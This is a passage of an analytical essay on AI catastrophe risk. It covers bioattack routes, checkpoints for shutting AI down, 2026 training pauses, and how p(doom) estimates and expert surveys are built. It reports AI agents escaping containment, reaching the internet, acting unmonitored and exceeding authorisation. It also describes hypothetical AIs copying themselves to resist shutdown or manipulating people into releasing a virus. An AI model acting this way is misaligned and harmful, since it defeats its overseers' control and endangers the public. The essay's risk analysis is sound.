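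There is some historical support for Xing's view. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and a lot of money, but its attempts to attack people with biological weapons in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, but did not come close to threatening the country's survival.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that an AI could work through people. Many scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, and he finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking one of them into making and releasing a virus. The Existential Risk Observatory adds that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use it to hire people. It criticises RAND for assuming that an AI would need capable robots, but according to the passages in The Sociable, RAND's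 team said an AI would need either robots or human assistance. Robots would become essential only later, when the disease had killed the helpers and the AI still had to reach isolated survivors.

Human helpers would make an attack possible, but they could also expose it. If 20 people each had an independent 10% chance of becoming suspicious and telling the police, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them would. An AI could reduce this risk by dividing the work so that each person saw only a harmless part. It would still have to get the materials past the controls that Xing describes, because a supplier has the same reasons to question an order whether a person or an AI is behind it. Persuasion can also fail, as it did when an AI agent in the UK's tests tried to get malicious code past a software maintainer.

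### A trial with novices

The best experiment on whether AI helps people with laboratory work is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Language models already outperformed experts in written tests of biological knowledge and of how to fix failed experiments. The trial tested whether they would also help beginners in a laboratory. Earlier studies of practical work had involved ten people or fewer, or had lasted only a short time.

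The trial ran from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. All the novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks of the kind that virologists perform. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not later choose a method that gave a more striking answer.

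Of the people with language models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range for that figure was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made people less successful.

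These results support Xing's view that practical skill matters a great deal, and that a model's written test score does not show how much it can help someone in a laboratory. But the trial does not rule out that AI helps, because only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. Even if language models had doubled the chance of finishing, the trial would probably not have detected it.

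The trial also leaves three larger questions open. It used models from mid-2025, and developers have released far more capable ones since. It studied beginners, but a trained biologist might know which advice to trust and how to carry it out. A person was in charge throughout, so the trial did not test whether an AI could run a laboratory itself or recruit experts who already had the skills.

### How far AI depends on people

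AI systems run on computers that people build, power and repair. RAND's team thought that if a disease killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". A speaker in *Why They Disagree* argues that superintelligence will arrive before machines can maintain themselves. If such a system brought down civilisation, it would stop working while some people were still alive.

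An AI's dependence on human workers is a strong argument against extinction in the near future, but a weaker one against mass death. An AI would need the people who run power stations, mines and chip factories, and the people who feed and supply them. Nobody knows how many people that would be, but it is probably far fewer than the world's 8.3 billion. An AI whose only goal was to keep running could therefore let a very large number of people die. The argument also assumes that the AI would understand its dependence and try to preserve itself. A badly designed system might do neither, and could cause a disaster that also shut it down.

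The protection would disappear if machines could build and repair one another. Discussing Elon Musk's plans for self-replicating robots, Nate Soares told CNN that robots able to build energy systems and more robot factories would be a kind of "mechanical life form", and that people might not notice when it became too late to switch AI off. CNN replied that Musk had repeatedly missed his own deadlines for bringing Optimus robots to consumers, and that the robots were far from being able to build each other.

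Business Today describes a disagreement at MIT Technology Review that is partly about timing. One contributor sees no realistic way for AI with present-day abilities to kill everyone. Another is more cautious, because some developments that people once dismissed as speculation have since become plausible. They could both be right, since present abilities may not remain a good guide for long.

### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

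An AI system's dependence on people also gives them opportunities to intervene. Steven Pinker's solution to an all-powerful, malevolent computer that nobody could switch off was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity at first, since it would need people much as people need the plants that produce oxygen. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, and people could reconsider at many points before they built one.

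Swoboda and colleagues turn this line of thought into the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Its first step is that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after a series of checkpoints, which include:

- whether people build it at all
- whether they give up control of the energy and computers it needs
- whether they create a fully automated economy
- whether they give it access to weapons of mass destruction
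- whether they can still shut it down.

The next step is that people have an opportunity to intervene at each one. The conclusion is that they can prevent the catastrophe.

If the argument is right, the odds favour people, because they need to succeed only once. With five checkpoints and a 50% chance of success at each, they would have about a 97% chance of stopping the threat if the outcomes were independent, but they probably would not be. If fear of losing to a rival made a country ignore the first checkpoint, the same fear could make it automate its economy and arm its AI systems. In the extreme case, where people either succeed at every checkpoint or fail at every one, the chance of stopping the threat is only 50%.

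The conclusion that people can prevent a catastrophe also doesn't show that they will. Many smokers never quit, even though they are able to and have an opportunity every morning.

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the decision to build a superintelligence from the checkpoints after it exists, which they think would offer little protection. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, influence public opinion, and break into military systems without anyone giving it access. It could prepare for a shutdown by copying itself elsewhere, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. On this account, they might notice too late or be unable to act.

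Some of these replies are circular. Defining a superintelligence as better than people at everything relevant already implies that it will find a way past every obstacle. Physical limits could still apply. For example, a very large model needs a lot of specialised hardware, so it could not hide a working copy on just any computer. The replies also don't apply to weaker systems, such as the agents in Carlsmith's argument or those behind the Hugging Face attack, which people shut down. The later checkpoints could still work against such agents.

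Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising, but it would work only if people recognised that they were about to build something dangerous and everyone able to build it agreed not to. Models sometimes gain abilities that their developers did not predict, and methods for looking inside them can produce explanations that are convincing but wrong. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI work, but no leading company joined it. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that companies that would not pause then could not be relied on to do so when the stakes were higher.

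### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

That conclusion needs some revision, because OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models more than once in 2026. In August it announced that it had halted part of their training for two weeks, Axios reported. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

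Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest real example of the first checkpoint in use. The company found a worrying tendency before release and gave up a product it had planned to sell, although no law required it to and the model had not yet caused a public disaster. However, a model withheld from customers can remain on the company's own computers. Most of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack were copies of an unreleased model.

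OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents try to escape from their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown security flaws in open-source software, moved from one system to another, reached the live internet, and communicated across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it restarted training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used in web software. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in the source code in February, without knowing that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. An AI company's barriers therefore depend partly on software that other people maintain, and on how quickly those people release fixes.

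Both pauses came after agents had got past their barriers. Responding after a failure works if early failures are small and somebody notices them. In 2026 the failures were mostly small, but companies often noticed them late. A delay of nearly two months, as with the Medicare break-in, would matter little if a plan took 30 years. It would matter a great deal if the threat were a disease, since Covid-19 reached most countries within about three months of the first reports.

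Detection may also become harder if models keep getting harder to monitor. METR and the safety research group Redwood Research piloted a review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and published their findings on 22 October. One weakness they found could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

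In its own, more favourable tests, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from the monitors. This is evidence that the monitors work, but a capable agent might still find a difficult route. The tests also used the models OpenAI had at the time, and a later model might succeed where those failed.

Competition limits what any one company can achieve by stopping. OpenAI said that even an 11-day pause was costly. Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous system within a year, and each had a 90% chance of stopping in time. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would stop would be only about 59%. A shared rule would help because each company could stop without falling behind the others. OpenAI has proposed shared standards for this reason, but companies had no such binding agreement when it paused.

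Political support for such a rule is uncertain. Most Americans in the autumn polls wanted AI development to slow down, but President Trump promised at the end of September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Even Vermeer, who finds extinction plausible, opposes shutting down AI development because the benefits are likely to be large and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear stockpiles, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve disease monitoring and fund AI safety research. The first three measures would make the routes that RAND studied harder for an AI or a person to use. They would help much less against a gradual takeover, which might not involve weapons.

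If a company failed to stop a dangerous system, governments would have to respond, and they have had little practice. RAND researchers have begun to study the problem. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) recommends that governments and developers build stronger safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers and recommended a response. The real incidents of 2026 were easier to handle than the one in the exercise, because people could still switch the agents off once they knew what the agents were doing.

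## What a 10 percent chance of extinction claims

Many people who worry about AI sum up their view as a p(doom), or probability of doom. Evan Hubinger's is more than 10%. Other people quote similar numbers but mean something different, just as two forecasts of a 10% chance of rain differ if one covers this afternoon and the other covers this week.

Anyone giving a p(doom) needs to specify the event, such as extinction or a loss of control, and the period in which it might happen. They also need to state what they assume about other conditions, such as whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether governments restrict it.

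### What the best-known figures refer to

Hubinger's claim is unusually complete. The event is the death of all humans, and the period is the decade to about 2036. He attached no condition, so his figure should already allow for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence by then, or that governments intervene.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) puts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate at between 10% and 20%, and Common Dreams repeats the figure as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Neither gives a time period. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

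Other well-known estimates cover catastrophe in general, not just extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 10–25% chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and Yoshua Bengio, who gave a 20% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome. Both descriptions also fit disasters that most people would survive.

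*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets the lowest bar. It surveyed 272 experts about outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030. A large enough cyberattack could meet that bar without killing anyone. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of such an outcome if society carried on as usual, but only five if governments and companies took practical precautions.

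Some forecasters make conditional claims. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Someone who accepted this estimate but saw a 50% chance that regulation would remove the danger would put the overall risk at 35%. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, gave a condition but no number. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him adding that "most people could die".

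We can also work backward from the overall risk to the risk if superintelligence is built. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and there is no risk without it, an overall risk of 10% means a 20% risk once someone builds it. If it has only a 20% chance of arriving, the same 10% means a 50% risk. Two people who agree on how dangerous superintelligence would be can still give very different figures for the next decade if they disagree about how likely it is to arrive by then.

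Low estimates are often as vague as high ones. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* puts the chance of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but such a catastrophe might or might not mean extinction. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, declines to give a number and says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

| Who | Figure | Event | Stated period | Stated condition |
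|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | All humans die | Ten years | None |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | None | None |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None | None |
| Williams | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Bates | 1.6% | Catastrophe from out-of-control AGI | None | None |

These details easily get lost when people repeat a figure. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, omits Hubinger's "more than", and the summary adds "without proper safeguards", which makes his estimate conditional. The summary of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "this decade", which could shorten Hubinger's ten years to about four. The article itself correctly says "within the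 next decade".

### Ten percent over ten years

If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years works out at about 1% a year. Let r be the yearly risk. Humanity survives the decade only if it survives each of the ten years, so:

(1 − r)^10 = 0.9, which gives r ≈ 0.0105, or 1.05%

That annual risk, about 1%, is roughly the chance that an American man of 60 will die in the next year. At the same rate, the risk over a century would be 65%. A 10% risk spread over a century is only about 0.1% a year. Hinton's 10–20% could imply a higher or much lower annual risk than Hubinger's estimate, depending on the period he has in mind.

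The yearly risk is probably not constant, however. Hubinger called the risk from existing models low, so most of his 10% presumably falls in later years, when systems might be improving themselves. If the risk were zero for the first five years and constant for the next five, it would be about 2.1% in each of those later years.

The timing of the risk affects what people should conclude if nothing has happened by 2031. Someone who assumed a constant rate would then put the risk for the remaining five years at about 5%, while someone who expected all of the risk to fall in the second half would still put it at 10%.

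### What surveys of experts have found

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its latest results are the newest from a large survey that asks about extinction. It published them in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The survey asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The question has no deadline or condition, and it includes futures in which everyone lives but people have lost power for good. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the result on television as a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all if we keep building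 it", which leaves out disempowerment and adds a condition.

The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents raise their answers. In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the median would have been lower if slightly more of them had answered below 10%.

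Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the middle half of the researchers' answers ran from 1% to 25%, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew its list from.

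Wording also affects the answers. AI Impacts randomly assigns several versions of the question to check how stable the answers are, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023, the median was 10% for a version that asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, and 5% for the general question, which covers that cause and every other. The probability from all causes cannot be lower than the probability from one of them. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result shows that a difference between 5% and 10% may mean very little.

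Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a broader objection, that asking about extinction in this way encourages people to take the idea seriously. A separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, provides some evidence for this. When asked an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. But the two results are compatible because, as in the public polls, how much people worry about a danger is different from how likely they think it is.

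Who is asked can affect the answer more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of people attending a Harvard event on the subject, and their average answer beforehand was 50.5%. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at one university gave 60–80%, others thought the risk was low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

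A more recent Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, from October 2026, found that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also reports that 38% considered malicious use the main danger of the next ten years.

Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 2023, the range for 90% of human researchers was 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what they learned in training, including published polls. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence, and people who ask a chatbot about the risk may wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

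### A debate that changed few minds

Surveys collect opinions without testing them against each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to add that test in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in various catastrophic risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events over months or a few years. Participants worked in teams, exchanged arguments and were offered rewards for persuading each other.

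After months of argument, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. The gap had hardly narrowed. This is discouraging, because if the groups had disagreed only because each had information the other lacked, sharing it should have brought them closer.

Neither group clearly deserves more trust. Specialists know more about AI, but people who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters have shown good judgement about ordinary events, but those usually have precedents, and no one has a record of predicting extinctions. The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, so neither group's figures reflect the progress since then.

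### Carlsmith's multiplication

Most people who give a p(doom) do not explain how they reached it. Joseph Carlsmith did, in his 2021 report, by giving each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful planning agents becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
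| Safe agents are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some deployed agents seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The chance that all six are true is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

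Carlsmith called the inputs "subjective, unstable", and thought he might add a percentage point or two for disasters that did not fit all the premises. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Modest changes to the inputs are enough to produce a revision of that size. The figures below are illustrations and not his own:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Third premise raised from 40% to 60% | 7.7% |
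| First premise raised to 95% and third to 60% | 11.3% |
| Every premise 10 points higher (the last one capped at 100%) | 12.7% |
| Every premise 10 points lower | 1.6% |

Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of the third premise is 30%, 40% or 50%. Lowering all six inputs by ten points gives an answer of 1.6%, while raising them by ten points, up to a maximum of 100%, gives 12.7%, nearly eight times as much. That range covers almost the whole gap between the estimates of a sceptic such as Bates and an alarmed insider such as Hubinger.

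Carlsmith also estimated the chance of humanity's permanent disempowerment, rather than its extinction. If Ryan Greenblatt's guess about how often a takeover would lead to extinction is right, Carlsmith's original 5% would imply about a 1.3% chance of extinction by 2070.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead because the result depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, but twelve give 7%. An author can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument into enough steps, because people are reluctant to assign each one a probability of 98% or 99%, even when that may be right. A long chain also leaves out other ways the same disaster might happen, which the extra point or two was meant to cover.

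Bates argues, for a different reason, that the average can be a poor guide when the inputs are very uncertain. Suppose an argument has two steps, each with a true probability of either 10% or 90%, at even odds. The product could be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The average is 25%, but three times out of four the real risk is no more than 9%. Bates uses this kind of reasoning to conclude that the risk of catastrophe is more likely than not below 3%.

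This helps describe what the world is probably like, but it doesn't justify acting as if the risk were low. Someone who must decide before learning which case is real should use 25%, because the 81% case would be disastrous and is as likely as either 9% case. The median is the better guide only if they can find out more first.

### Whether the numbers are false precision

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) calls the use of such figures "pseudo-quantification". An insurer can work out the risk of a car crash from millions of past journeys, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion and the record of past impacts. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so a forecaster can only turn a personal judgement into a number. The number then looks like a measurement to people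 who don't know where it came from.

Some of those who give the numbers agree. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. Expert guesses can also be unstable. The AI Impacts survey asked researchers about two events that sound nearly the same, and their answers were 56 years apart. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that it would be possible to automate every occupation by 2098.

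Experience will not correct these estimates in time either. A weather forecaster who says 10% too often can soon see the mistake by comparing many forecasts with the weather, but surviving for ten years reveals little about the risk of extinction. If someone starts out thinking the risk over those ten years is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, survival lowers the chance that the 10% figure was right only from 50% to 47%, even though the two figures differ by a factor of a hundred.

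The usual reply is that nobody can avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. A government that lets companies build superintelligence without restrictions is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept, and one that bans it is acting as if the risk were too large. Stating a number at least lets other people ask where it came from.

On the newsletter of the psychologist Gary Marcus, a doctoral researcher who models AI risk adds that p(doom) matters only in relation to particular decisions. The useful question is whether the risk is above the level at which a given measure becomes worthwhile. Consider a measure that would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, whatever that risk is. Let p be the risk without the measure, and value each of 8.3 billion lives at $1 million, less than a tenth of the figure American regulators use. The measure is worth its cost if:

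p × 0.1 × 8.3 billion × $1 million > cost

If the measure costs $100 billion, it is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.012%. The estimates from Bates, Hubinger and the median superforecaster would all be well above that level if they referred to the same event. If the measure costs $20 trillion, perhaps because it delays valuable technology for years, p has to be above 2.4%. Someone who estimates p at 1.6% should reject the measure at that cost, and someone who estimates it at 10% should support it.

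A reader of Hanania's essay argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. That is true for independent testing or better security, where the dispute over p(doom) matters much less than its prominence suggests. But the dispute matters a great deal for a long worldwide pause. The available estimates help least with that decision, because some are above the probability at which a pause would be worthwhile and others are below it. The calculation also assumes that the measure would reduce the risk by a tenth, which may be as hard to know as the risk itself.

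Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments must act under uncertainty. They favour policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. This is sensible as far as it goes, but it is not neutral, because a government that rules out every measure that would be wasteful if the risk were negligible is in effect assuming a low probability. Estimates too unreliable to justify a pause also cannot show that a pause is unnecessary.

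The objection is strongest when 10% is treated as a finding. Axios notes that inside an AI company, the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Listeners can then infer that a well-informed person takes extinction seriously without expecting it, but not whether the risk is nearer 2% or 20%.

The reply works best against people who assume the risk is zero because no reliable number exists. A p(doom) that counts only extinction leaves out every lesser disaster, and Breakthrough Journal argues that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. Someone who gave extinction a 0.1% chance and a disaster that kills hundreds of millions a 5% chance would still have good reason to want much stricter control of AI.
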